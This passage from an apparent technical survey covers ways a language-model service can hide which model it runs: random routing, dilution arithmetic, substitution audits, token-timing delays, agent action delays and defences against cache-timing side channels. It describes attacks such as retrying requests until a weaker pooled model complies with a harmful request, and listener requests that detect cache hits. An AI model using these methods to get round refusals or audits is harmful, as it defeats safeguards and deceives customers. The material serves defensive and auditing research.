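A rewording filter leaves the first model's recommendations, mistakes and abilities in place. A service can vary those too by having different models answer different requests. A program called a router chooses the model for each request. Routers are usually used to save money or spread the load, but one meant to hide the model would choose at random. LLMmap's defence did this only for refusals and self-descriptions, whereas full routing covers every answer.

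### Moving target defence

Random routing is a form of moving target defence, an older family of security methods in which a system keeps changing so that what an attacker has learned about it becomes outdated. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work on fault tolerance in the 1970s, when engineers ran several independently written versions of the same program. Defenders have since applied it to network addresses, port numbers, operating systems and the layout of programs in memory. The designer of any such defence has to decide what to change, how and when. In random routing, the router changes the model by picking one at random for each request or each new session.

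Machine-learning researchers first tried the idea on much smaller models. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) is designed to protect image classifiers from slightly altered pictures that make them give the wrong label. An attacker who finds such a picture for a fixed classifier can reuse it indefinitely. Morphence makes several copies of one classifier and changes each copy's weights slightly at random. It then retrains the copies on differently transformed images, partly to recover the accuracy lost to the random changes, and trains some of them to resist altered pictures. A detector judges whether each incoming picture has been altered, and the result determines which group of copies may answer. The most confident copy in that group supplies the label. After a set number of queries, a new set of copies replaces the old one.

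Morphence was meant to make attacks fail, not to hide which classifier was running. Its method of copying models would do little to disguise a language model, because a lightly modified model keeps most of its fingerprint, as Llama 3.1 8B did after its refusals were removed. A service that wants to hide its model therefore needs models from different families, and the number of good ones is limited. An observer can store reference answers from all of them. These answers remain valid when the service changes its pool, so the observer only has to run the test again to update the result.

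### The dilution calculation

Suppose two services each have a main model, A and B. Each service sends a randomly chosen share ρ (rho) of its requests to the same pool of other models and answers the rest with its main model. An observer measures some feature whose average is μA for model A, μB for model B and μP for the pool. The averages for the two services are then:

service A: (1 − ρ) × μA + ρ × μP

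service B: (1 − ρ) × μB + ρ × μP

The pool contributes equally to both averages, so its contribution cancels out when the observer subtracts one from the other. This leaves (1 − ρ) × (μA − μB), the original difference multiplied by 1 − ρ. In the sample-size formula, the number of measurements is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the observer needs roughly 1/(1 − ρ)² times as many queries, or four times as many if half the requests go to the pool.

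For example, suppose A opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly", B 40% and the pool 50%. An observer who counts these openings and accepts an error of 2.5% each way needs 92 queries without routing and 380 if half the requests go to the pool. (The second figure is slightly more than four times the first because mixing also adds a little scatter.)

This rule overstates the defender's protection if A has a habit that no other model shares. Suppose A uses a certain phrase in 20% of its answers, while B and the pool never use it. A single appearance then shows that the service uses A, so the observer only has to keep sending queries until the phrase appears. The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

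| Share of requests sent to the pool | Queries to tell A from B by "Certainly" | Queries to see A's unique phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 14 |
| 50% | 380 | 29 |
| 75% | 1,533 | 59 |
| 90% | 9,600 | 149 |

Sending 90% of requests to the pool multiplies the observer's work by about 100 if models share the behaviour being observed, but by only about 10 if the behaviour is unique to one model.

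Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prove a similar result for gateways that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. If the cheaper model often gives answers that would be very unusual for the advertised one, the number of queries needed to detect the substitution grows in inverse proportion to the cheaper model's share of the answers. Otherwise it grows with the inverse square of that share. Their measurements for pairs of different commercial models were close to inverse proportion. An observer needed roughly 8 queries when the second model supplied 40% of the answers, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. At these batch sizes, a mixed batch looked less typical of the advertised model than a genuine one 95% of the time. A practical test with few false alarms needs more queries. Even so, routing among clearly different models probably gives less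 protection than the inverse-square rule suggests.

### Identifying the pool

If both services send every request to the pool, they become identical, so the observer can no longer tell them apart. But the observer can still find out which models are in the pool.

An observer can most easily work out which models a service mixes when a single answer is enough to identify its model. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on five models identified the source of one ordinary answer 97.1% of the time. If a service used those five models equally, 20 answers would include at least one from each model 94% of the time, and the observer could attribute nearly all of them correctly. Mixing hides little in this case because the observer can sort the answers by model and count them. Metadata and timing could help with the sorting, for instance if billed token counts depend on which model's tokenizer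 was used.

Short answers carry less evidence, but with many of them an observer can still estimate each model's share. A classifier gives each answer a probability for each candidate model. Suppose it gives model A an average probability of 0.8 for A's own answers and 0.1 for model B's. If the average over a service's answers is 0.45, A must have written half of them. With more candidates, the observer can compute the shares that best reproduce all the averages.

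Zhang and colleagues used this method to estimate each model's share of the answers in mixtures of three or four models from a library of 17. One model supplied more than half the answers, and each added model supplied 15% or 20%. With 200 short random strings per mixture, the largest error in any added model's share was typically 3 to 4 percentage points. The method fails if two models answer so similarly that different shares would produce the same averages. An observer of a hidden service would also have to work out which candidate models are in the mixture, which is probably harder than estimating their shares.

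A pool of models, like a list of refusal templates, hides a company only if several services share it, for example through a common gateway. But with random routing, even an attacker who knows the pool has to guess which model will answer the next request.

### Choosing per request or per session

If a router picks a model at random for each request, a single conversation can contain answers from several models. LLMmap combines eight answers on the assumption that they all came from one model, so this mixing should make it less accurate, at least until the observer retrains it on mixtures or classifies each answer separately. An observer who does either can identify every model in the pool in one long session.

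If the router chooses a model once per session, all the answers in a conversation come from that model. The observer can identify it as easily as if there were no router, but has to open more sessions to find the others. With five equally likely models, the observer needs 21 sessions for a 95% chance of reaching them all. At eight questions per session, that is only 168 queries.

The two schedules differ more in how an attacker can use the result. A user who identifies the model under per-session routing can send it a tailored attack in the same session, whereas under per-request routing, knowing which model wrote the last answer doesn't help predict which will write the next. Like fixed noise, per-session routing works better against websites that an AI agent visits than against users, because a site that identifies the model behind one visit may still be wrong about the next.

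The switching schedule also affects tests for a mixture. Zhang and colleagues' calculations treat each request as a separate random draw. If a service instead sends 10% of its sessions to a second model, an observer who asks all 80 questions in one session will miss that model nine times out of ten. The observer needs 29 sessions for a 95% chance of encountering it. Switching models partway through a conversation may make them even harder to identify, because Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a conversation's earlier text can obscure the identity of a model that takes over.

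### Evidence from audits of model substitution

Most of the evidence on mixed services comes from research on model substitution, where a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests produces the same kind of mixture as a random router.

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a service that always runs model M from one that routes 10% of its requests to another model. This is the dilution problem with ρ = 90% and a pool that contains only M, because the two services behave identically for 90% of requests and differ in the rest. By the inverse-square rule, the auditor should need about 100 times as many queries as for a complete substitution. A pool of several models would make the answers more varied and would probably make the difference harder to detect.

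#### Two tests that struggle with small shares

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from quantised copies, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. Their test needs only the service's text and sample answers from the genuine model. It measures how often answers from the two sources have the same token in the same position, and compares this with how often answers from the same source do. They used 25 prompts and simulated 100 audits for each mixture. When the quantised copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm in about 5% of audits, the same as its false-alarm rate for an honest service.

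Quantised copies of a model are very hard to distinguish from the original even without mixing. When Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to do so, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. Mixing is therefore most effective between models that are already nearly alike, which have the fewest differences to hide. A pool of quantised copies would conceal which copy produced an answer but not which model they all came from.

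The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, requires the auditor to run the genuine model locally. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and has the local model answer each prompt 100 times.
2. The local model scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens come, on average.
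3. The auditor notes where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.
4. If the service runs the genuine model, every rank is equally likely. If the 100 ranks are spread unevenly, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. For copies quantised to 4 bits, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, depending on the model. If the detection rate rises evenly from near 0 to near 1, the test would detect half of all cases when very roughly 36% to 61% of requests go to the substitute. A hidden jailbreak prompt changes the answers far more, and its averages of 0.86 to 0.90 imply a share of about 10% to 14%.

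#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and an auditor whose test ignores this may accuse them of substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for such differences. The auditor uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks typical, and counts the answers that still stand out. This works because a provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that remain odd at any temperature.

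They tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, against real answers from several possible substitutes. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request style. With 5% substitution, it caught between 54% and 96% of cases when the substitute came from a different model family. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and needed two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

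One substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, which is the previous release of one of the advertised models, was much harder to detect when it ran on its developer's own platform. When it ran on another provider's servers and supplied 25% of the longer answers, the test detected it 98% of the time with 200 requests. On the developer's platform, the rate was 7%, and doubling the number of requests did not help. How a provider runs a model can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, which makes it hard to predict how difficult a given pool will be to detect.

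Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank-based test and the token-matching test so that both tolerated the same honest settings. With 200 requests, neither test detected any cases in which a close relative of the advertised model answered 10% of requests.

#### An audit that needs no weights

IRIS, the audit by Zhang and colleagues, also works on closed models if the auditor can get genuine answers from a trusted source. The auditor asks the service for short random strings, such as digits or coin flips, and counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. An honest service also gives some unusual replies, so the auditor first measures their normal rate and then checks whether the audited service exceeds it.

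The main test used 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 queries, IRIS detected a second model in 30% of audits on average when that model supplied 10% of the answers, in 67% when it supplied 20%, and in 85% when it supplied 30%. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their random strings were too similar or because the advertised model had no distinctive patterns. The auditor can detect the second model without samples from it. When Zhang and colleagues removed its samples from the library, detection at a 30% share fell only from 85% to 78%.

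The table gives the approximate share at which each test catches half of all cases.

| Test | What the auditor needs besides the service's text | Queries | Share caught about half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching, Cai and colleagues | Sample answers from the genuine model | Repeated answers to 25 prompts | More than 20% for 8-bit copies |
| Rank-based, Zhu and colleagues | The genuine model running locally | 100 | Very roughly 36% to 61% for 4-bit copies |
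| API-TAIL, Mei and colleagues | The genuine model's weights | 200 | 5% or less for other families, 10% or less for most relatives |
| IRIS, Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a trusted source | 80 | Between 10% and 20% for most pairs |

The rows suggest that a service gains little by sending a modest share of its requests to a pool, although they are not a fair ranking because the substitutes differ. API-TAIL could usually detect a 10% difference within a few hundred requests, which an ordinary customer might send anyway. To hide its main model from such a test, a service would have to use it for well under 10% of requests, too small a share for a main model.

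### Measured costs

Experiments have measured two of the costs of a pool, though not in services that use routing to hide their model.

Random routing makes answers worse on average if the models differ in ability. In the benchmark tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B solved 88% of a set of school mathematics problems and Llama 3 8B solved 65%. Choosing between them with equal probability would give about 77%, and a user who asked the same question twice might get a right answer and then a wrong one. A quantised copy of the larger model solved 87%, so mixing it with the original would barely reduce accuracy, but it would also do almost nothing to disguise the model. A service therefore needs equally good models from different families.

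A pool also exposes the service to its weakest model, because users can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They studied image classifiers that add random noise to a picture before labelling it. If such a defence resists a certain altered picture 95% of the time, an attacker who submits the picture 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that uses the same noise every time gives the same result on every attempt. In the experiments, the random version resisted fewer attacks than the fixed one once attackers could retry, and the gap grew with the number of attempts.

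If a service routes requests at random among five language models, and one complies with a harmful request that the other four refuse, a user has a 20% chance of reaching that model on each attempt and an 89% chance of reaching it at least once in ten attempts. Keeping each session on one model slows the user down only if new sessions are hard to open. The service could apply the same safety filter to every model's answers, but its safety would then depend on that filter instead of on its strictest model.

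Randomness helped against some attackers in the same study. The defence DiffPure uses random noise to clean up a picture before classifying it. Against attackers who could study the defence and search for a picture that would fool it, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%. If language models behave similarly, two or three models might give most of the benefit of a larger pool, but Lucas and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

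### Expected costs

Routing has other drawbacks, but their size in a real service is uncertain. The easiest to estimate is the loss of prompt-cache savings, which occurs because one model can't use computation cached by another. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, and each adds 1,000 tokens. A single model with a cache processes about 10,000 new tokens over the conversation. If a router picks one of five models at random for each turn, and each model caches what it has read, the total rises to about 32,000, because each model has to process all the text added since it was last picked. Without any cache, the total would be 55,000. Picking one model per session avoids most of this loss, although every model still needs its own stored copy of a shared system prompt.

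Random routing also makes behaviour harder to reproduce. A developer who reports a wrong answer may not be able to trigger it again. Cai and colleagues expect undisclosed model substitution to hinder research and invalidate benchmarks run through an API, and random routing would have the same effect.

Uneven answers may bother ordinary users as well. Models differ in tone, answer length and willingness to help, so if a conversation switches between them, one answer could contradict another, or one model could refuse to continue a task that another had started. Per-session routing prevents changes within a conversation but not from one day to the next.

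The operator has to maintain every model in the pool. A system prompt that works well for one may need rewriting for another, and each new release has to be tested again for quality and safety. If the operator runs the models on its own hardware, it also has to keep several loaded, even when one could handle the traffic. Renting them through APIs avoids this, but every supplier sees some of the users' requests.

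## Adding delays to hide timing

Random routing changes which model answers a request, but each answer still arrives at the pace of the model that generated it. An eavesdropper can measure that pace by timing the packets, even without being able to read the answer. A service can disguise the pace by delaying tokens, which makes users wait longer but leaves the text unchanged.

### Why models write at different speeds

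A language model has to pass each new token through all its layers before it can write the next one. This usually takes longer in a model with more parameters, and also depends on the model's design and the chip. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for 16 small open models run on one graphics card. The average time between tokens ranged from 2.9 ms for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, to 9.9 ms for Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion.

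The time per token depends on more than model size. A version of IBM's Granite 3 with 3 billion parameters took 7.2 ms per token, while the larger Llama 2 7B took 6.2 ms. When the researchers made six models repeat identical text, each model's timing had its own mixture of spikes, regular pauses and small fluctuations. On the same computer's main processor, the average times rose to between 20 and 140 ms. Inter-token times therefore identify a model together with its hardware, so an observer needs new reference measurements whenever the provider changes chips.

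Some models are almost equally fast. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B averaged 6.20 and 6.29 ms between tokens, each with a standard deviation of about 0.6 ms. By the sample-size formula, an observer on the same machine who used only the average gap would need about 600 tokens to tell them apart.

A commercial server's response times already vary because it serves many customers at once. Sun and Xiao explain in *Where the Savings Go* that the main inference engines work in steps. A step can generate one more token of every answer in progress, and in many engines it also processes part of any newly arrived prompts. One customer's long prompt can lengthen the gaps between tokens in everybody else's answers. This variation makes models harder to tell apart, but the operator doesn't control it, and it largely disappears when the server has little traffic.

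### Identifying models over a network

Alhazbi and colleagues also measured how sending responses over a network affects this timing. Over a local network, the average gap rose by less than 1 ms, but the standard deviation rose from about 1 ms or less to between 5 and 9 ms. They then put the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, where the client could see only packets, each of which may carry several tokens. The average interval between packets ranged from 57 to 176 ms, depending on the model, with standard deviations of 100 to 306 ms. The models' distributions overlapped so much that plotting them no longer separated large models from small ones.

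A neural network did better once the researchers changed its input. Trained on raw packet times and sizes, it memorised its training recordings and failed on others. The researchers then summarised each half-second of traffic as 36 features, such as the average interval between packets, how regular the intervals were, the highest burst rate and the correlation between packet size and timing. The network read 128 overlapping half-seconds together, or about 13 seconds of traffic. On new recordings of the 16 small models, its F1 score was above 0.85 for most of them. The main exceptions were Microsoft's Phi models, which it confused with one another, scoring around 0.6 to 0.7.

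The more realistic test used ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which the researchers accessed through the companies' websites. They trained the network on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it under three conditions. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Test traffic | Average F1, weighted by the number of samples per model |
|---|---|
| Recorded on a different day | 85% |
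| Recorded in Sweden, after training in Qatar | 74% |
| Sent through a VPN server in Germany | 71% |

A VPN (virtual private network) sends traffic through an extra server, which adds delays that were absent from the neural network's training data. An observer who had trained the neural network on VPN traffic would probably have scored higher.

These results don't measure timing alone, since the features include packet sizes. Each company's website may also bundle tokens into packets in its own way, so the network could have partly learned to recognise the serving system rather than the model. That would explain why many of its mistakes involved confusing models from the same company.

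Alhazbi and colleagues did not test delays as a defence. They considered a reseller that passes off somebody else's model as its own, and assumed it would not randomise its timing because doing so would make the service worse and arouse suspicion. Whether users would notice depends on how the service adds the delays.

### Random delays and random release times

Models A and B have average inter-token times of 30 and 33 ms, each with a standard deviation of 5 ms. Adding a random delay of 0 to 69 ms to every gap lengthens a 500-token answer by about 17 seconds. If the server instead buffers finished tokens and holds each one for a random time of up to 69 ms, the answer finishes at most 69 ms later. But these holds, often called jitter, almost cancel in the average gap, because each one lengthens the gap before its token and shortens the gap after it. An observer who averages the gaps over a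 long answer can therefore still tell A from B.

To see how little remains, let gᵢ be the time at which the model finishes token i, and Jᵢ the time for which the server holds it. The gap between tokens i and i + 1 is then:

(gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ) + (Jᵢ₊₁ − Jᵢ)

When the observer adds up all the gaps in an answer of n tokens, every hold except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average gap is therefore:

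(gₙ − g₁)/(n − 1) + (Jₙ − J₁)/(n − 1)

The first term is the model's true average, and the second is the only remaining effect of the jitter. With a standard deviation of 20 ms per hold, the difference between two independent holds has a standard deviation of about 28 ms. Dividing by the 499 gaps in a 500-token answer gives 0.06 ms, one-fiftieth of the difference between A and B. The model's own variation shifts the average about four times as much as the jitter does.

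The server must release tokens in order, so some have to wait for the one before. Even then, no token waits longer than 69 ms, and the cancellation still works.

The recordings from Qatar and Sweden show a similar effect, because a network also delays each packet by a varying amount. For 15 of the 16 small models, the average interval between packets was about 17 to 21 times the inter-token time on the server. The most likely explanation is that each packet carried a similar number of tokens and the network's delays cancelled out in the average. Individual intervals varied far too much to identify a model, but their averages still roughly followed the models' speeds.

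Buffered jitter scrambles individual gaps, so it could hide a model's spikes and regular pauses from an observer who sees only a few words. But a service has to change how long the whole answer takes to disguise the average speed.

### Releasing tokens at a fixed pace

A service can hide timing differences without randomness by releasing one token every 40 ms, whichever model is running. Models A and B both generate tokens faster than that, so finished tokens wait in a buffer and are sent at regular intervals. As long as the buffer isn't empty, the gaps between tokens carry no information about the model, though a header that reports the original processing time could still give it away.

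| Defence | Time added to a 500-token answer from A | Tokens needed to tell A from B by average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 43 |
| Random delay of 0 to 69 ms in every gap | 17 s | 726 |
| Buffered jitter of 0 to 69 ms | Less than 0.1 s | At most 64 |
| Fixed pace of 40 ms | 5 s | No number is enough while the buffer lasts |

In this example, the fixed pace adds less than a third as much time as the random delays do, and it hides more. Random delays have to be much larger than the difference they hide, whereas a fixed pace only has to be slower than the slowest model.

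Adding delays mainly slows fast models. For all 16 small models to run at the same speed on their graphics card, each would have to take about 11 ms per token. An answer of 500 tokens would then take 5.5 seconds, up from 5.0 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.5 for Llama 3.2 1B. Somebody reading four words a second would need about a minute and a half to read the answer and would hardly notice the delay. A program that needs the complete answer before its next step would wait almost four times as long for Llama, and an agent might repeat that wait dozens of times.

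As a compromise, a service could offer two paces, say 5.5 and 11 ms. Eight of the 16 models are quick enough for the faster one, so the observer learns one of the four bits needed to identify the model. The observer's chance of guessing the model rises from one in 16 to one in eight. Llama 3.2 1B would then finish in less than 3 seconds.

### When a fixed pace fails

A fixed pace stops working when the buffer runs empty, because the server cannot release a token that the model has not yet written. Suppose the service had chosen a pace of 30 ms per token for model B, which needs 33 ms to write each one. If the server held back the first token for 200 ms to build up a buffer, each token would use up 3 ms of it. The buffer would run out after about 67 tokens, and the observer would then see B's own speed.

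At a pace of 40 ms, B gains 7 ms per token instead, and a reserve of 20 ms at the start is almost always enough to cover its ordinary variation. Congestion is a bigger risk, especially early in an answer. If a busy server slows B to 50 ms per token at the start, the reserve runs out after two tokens. After 100 tokens at normal speed, the reserve would have grown to about 0.7 seconds, enough for about 70 slow tokens. Gaps at the start of an answer are therefore the most likely to reveal the model. The server can reveal less by waiting for the next multiple of 40 ms whenever it misses a release. The observer then sees that the model was late but not by exactly how much, although a slow model will still be late more often than a fast one.

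Exact timing is also difficult to achieve. Sun and Xiao tested fixed deadlines in a small experiment that ran only the matrix multiplications of Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment measured whether an observer could tell that a server had skipped some cached work, not which model it ran. With deadlines set to the expected duration of each step, the observer's advantage was 0.98. A graphics chip runs faster just after being idle, so a server that had skipped work missed fewer deadlines afterwards. Lengthening the deadlines by 2% lowered the advantage to 0.55, and at 5% the researchers could no longer detect a difference. In a repeat with no missed deadlines, the advantage at several settings was still between 0.19 and 0.57, because the release timer overshot and the overshoot varied by about 10 microseconds depending on the preceding idle time. An observer across the internet would find such a small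 difference much harder to measure.

Even if a service sends tokens at a perfectly regular pace, the length of the stream reveals how many tokens the answer contains. If one model answers a question in 300 tokens and another in 500, the answers last 12 and 20 seconds at 40 ms per token. The delay before the first token also depends on the model, so the service has to hold back the first token until a minimum time, the same for every model, has passed. Delays don't hide packet sizes, which need a separate defence. A pace that no other service uses would also identify the service, though not its model.

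### Delays between a browser agent's actions

The closest test of random delays as a defence against model identification involved browser agents rather than streamed tokens. Lugoloobi and colleagues had identified the models behind such agents with an F1 of up to 96%, and an average of 73% to 79% across all 14 models, depending on the task.

Without a defence, the classifier relied most on timing: how much an agent's pauses varied, how long it waited between clicks and how soon it first acted. The researchers added a random delay before each action, drawn uniformly between zero and a limit, and tested limits of up to 5 seconds. A classifier trained on undelayed sessions did much worse as the delays grew, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy on all four tasks.

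The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, including how widely their clicks were scattered over the page, what share of the clicks landed on links, and how many keypresses were keys such as Enter or Tab rather than ordinary characters. It still used some of the variation in timing. A random delay drawn uniformly from 0 to 5 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. If two models' average pauses differed by a second, an observer could therefore tell them apart after about 32 actions, ignoring the models' own variation.

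Another of their experiments indicates how much of the fingerprint would remain if a defence removed all timing information. The researchers used three open models and trained one classifier only on timing and another only on the content of the actions, with sessions from two inference engines in each case.

| Evidence available to the classifier | F1, averaged over three models |
|---|---|
| Timing and actions | 0.94 to 0.97 |
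| Timing only | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Actions only | 0.71 to 0.74 |

Guessing would score about 0.33, so perfect timing protection would have made these models harder to identify but far from anonymous.

An operator might respond by standardising the actions too. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with four models on a shopping task. They told every agent to begin with one short search, inspect the results in order, avoid revisiting pages and stop after choosing a product. The F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining it on agents that followed the procedure raised its F1 to 0.96. The instructions had changed each model's behaviour without making the models behave alike. A program that enforced the order, position and timing of every click might do better, but they did not test one.

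Retraining is easy for the observer. Fitting the classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds, and less than a third of the recorded sessions brought it close to its best score. The observer does need sessions that resemble the defended ones, but anyone who knows or can estimate the range of the delays could add similar delays to old recordings.

Delays would slow the agent considerably for its user. Delays of up to 5 seconds average 2.5, so 40 actions would take about 100 seconds longer, a third of the 300 seconds that Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed for each session. Their classifier scored 0.56 on average after 50 recorded events and 0.72 after 100. An agent that finished its task in fewer steps would therefore be harder to identify, and it would also save its user time.

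### Hiding cache hits with random delays

Delays can also conceal whether a service already had a prompt in its cache. A request that finds its text in the cache is called a hit, and one that doesn't is a miss. Cache status is a fact about the state of the infrastructure rather than the identity of the model, but in both cases an observer tries to detect a small difference in time and the defender tries to obscure it.

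Sun and Xiao show that a cache hit also makes the requests queued behind it finish earlier, because the engine can start on them sooner. On an idle server running Llama 3.1 8B, a hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. An observer can therefore send a guessed text, surround it with "listener" requests that each ask for a single token, and time the listeners. Even if the service perfectly disguised the response to the guess, the observer's advantage would still be between 0.96 and 0.99.

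Adding noise to every response covers the listeners too, but it takes a lot of noise. Suppose the observer places k listeners before the guess and k after it, and a hit shifts the second group by a time s relative to the first. The service adds an independent, normally distributed delay with standard deviation σ to each response. If the server's own variation is negligible, comparing the averages of the two groups gives an advantage of at least:

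2Φ(s ÷ (2σ√(2/k))) − 1

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The formula follows from the same reasoning as the sample-size formula, except that the observer compares two noisy averages, whose difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k).

The observer can adjust the lengths of the listeners so that even a short hit causes a shift of one whole engine step, about 156 ms on this server. Because 20 ms of noise is small compared with that shift, the formula gives an advantage of at least 0.994 with only one listener on each side.

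Sun and Xiao chose 20 ms of noise because an earlier proposal, KVGov, had reported that this amount stopped an attack in a simulation. They added the same noise to measurements from their idle server. The observer's advantage stayed between 0.986 and 0.989 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more, and for a 16-token hit when the listeners had suitable lengths. Only a 256-token hit without tuned listener lengths, which shifted the listeners by just 10 ms, became clearly harder to detect, with an advantage of 0.67. When other customers' traffic used up to half the server's capacity, an observer who knew the rhythm of the engine's steps still had an advantage of at least 0.987.

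Reducing the advantage to 0.1 took exponential delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the shift. These figures assume an observer who averages across the listeners. An observer who compared only the fastest responses would require even longer delays.

The formula assumes that the service draws each delay independently. If all responses after a certain moment were late by the same random amount, averaging more responses would not help an observer. Sun and Xiao leave some delays of this kind as an open problem. Rounding response times up to the next point on a fixed grid is not a safe alternative, because an observer who knows the grid can time a listener so that a miss would push it just past a grid point. The rounding then turns a tiny shift into a whole grid interval.

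### Making a hit look like a miss

A service can delay each cache hit until a miss would have been ready, instead of blurring the difference between them. It still saves computing capacity, which it can use for other requests. Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays responses only when a user appears to be guessing. To recover a private text, an attacker must try many continuations of the same opening, such as "The patient's diagnosis is" followed by one illness after another. Mirage counts the new continuations that each user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, it lets the first through at normal speed and locks the opening if a second follows soon after. It then holds every response under that opening until the 97th percentile of recent miss times, adjusted for prompt length, plus a small random amount. Only about 3% of misses are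 slower, so hits and misses nearly always take the same time.

In tests on Llama 3 8B, the first token took about 150 ms to arrive for a normal visitor and 418 ms for a request under a locked opening. On the larger DeepSeek 14B, one attack recovered 92.4% of the private entries with no defence in place and 0.2% with the Mirage defence.

Yan and Zhang also tried choosing the release time at random from the distribution of recent miss times, which sounds like a more natural disguise. They trained a classifier to rank hits above misses and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

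| Release rule | Classifier's score | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed high percentile | 0.53 | 35 ms |
| Random draw from all recent misses | 0.67 | 10 ms |
| Random draw from the slower misses | 0.55 | 12 ms |
| Random draw from a fitted curve | 0.58 | 23 ms |

The random rule that added the least delay leaked because the genuine misses during an attack were slower than typical recent ones, so some disguised hits came back suspiciously early. The other two random rules did well in some runs and badly in others because they depended on estimating rare slow responses from limited data. The fixed percentile added more delay but gave nearly the same result in every run.

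Mirage delays the whole stream by a constant amount. If it held back only the first token, the tokens generated in the meantime would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. But a constant delay leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged, so an observer who identifies models by those gaps would lose only the time to first token as a clue.

The rule that triggers the delays has two weaknesses. First, an observer with a single guess can test it before the lock takes effect. Second, the listeners described by Sun and Xiao begin with unrelated text, so Mirage would not delay them even when the guess itself was under a locked opening. Neither paper reports trying this attack on Mirage.

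*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) protects every request from the start. When a request matches text cached by someone outside its group, Isonomy works out when the request's "miss twin" would have finished. The twin is the same request, arriving at the same moment among the same traffic, but unable to use that text. It might have run on a different machine, because gateways tend to send a request to the machine that already holds its opening text. Isonomy therefore first works out where the gateway would have sent the request if it did not have access to the outsider's text.

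It can then find the twin's finishing time in two ways. One mode predicts how long each of the twin's steps would have taken and adds some randomness to the release time to cover prediction errors. The other puts a virtual request into the queue in the twin's place, and the engine releases the real response when the virtual request finishes. Where possible, the engine uses the virtual request's share of each step to process other customers' tokens.

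| | Mirage | Isonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Which responses it delays | All those under an opening that somebody seems to be probing | Every hit on text from outside the request's group |
| Release time | 97th percentile of recent misses, plus slight jitter | When the same request would have finished as a miss |
| What an observer can still tell | Classifier score of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing | Advantage of at most 0.07, against up to 0.98 without a defence |
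| Measured delay | About 270 ms more before the first token, during an attack | At most 0.25 s more at the 90th percentile of time to first token |

Isonomy's delay figure is for its prediction mode at full load. In that test, the mode kept 98.4% of the throughput of a server that shares its cache openly, while the common practice of sharing the cache only within an account kept 94.5%.

Like Mirage, Isonomy does nothing about listeners. Isonomy argues that this may not matter on large commercial services, and reports a test on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each trial sent a request with either a very long prompt or a short one, and another request just afterwards. The long prompt was easy to recognise from its own response, with an advantage of 0.79 to almost 1. The timing of the other request gave no detectable sign of which prompt had been sent, and the upper limits on the advantage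 were between 0.02 and 0.04. An operator with one or two servers should not rely on this result, because listeners worked very well in the laboratory.

Customers gain no speed from the text that Isonomy hides, because it delays each hit on that text until a miss would have arrived. Sun and Xiao prove in *Where the Savings Go* that this loss is unavoidable, since the benefit a customer can draw from text cached by other accounts is limited in proportion to the information the service leaks. Sending tokens at a fixed pace has a similar consequence. An operator that switches to a model that writes twice as fast can serve more customers with the same hardware, but it cannot give any of them faster answers without letting them detect the switch.

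## Padding, batching and dummy packets in encrypted streams

Releasing tokens at a fixed pace hides a model's speed, but the packets carrying them can still differ in size and grouping. A service can respond by padding its messages, batching several tokens into one message, or sending dummy packets that the user's software ignores.

### How tokens become packets

A token usually reaches the user in four steps:

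1. The model produces the token, such as "Port", the start of "Portugal".
2. The serving system wraps it in a short message, along with fields that change little, such as an identifier.
3. The TLS protocol encrypts the message.
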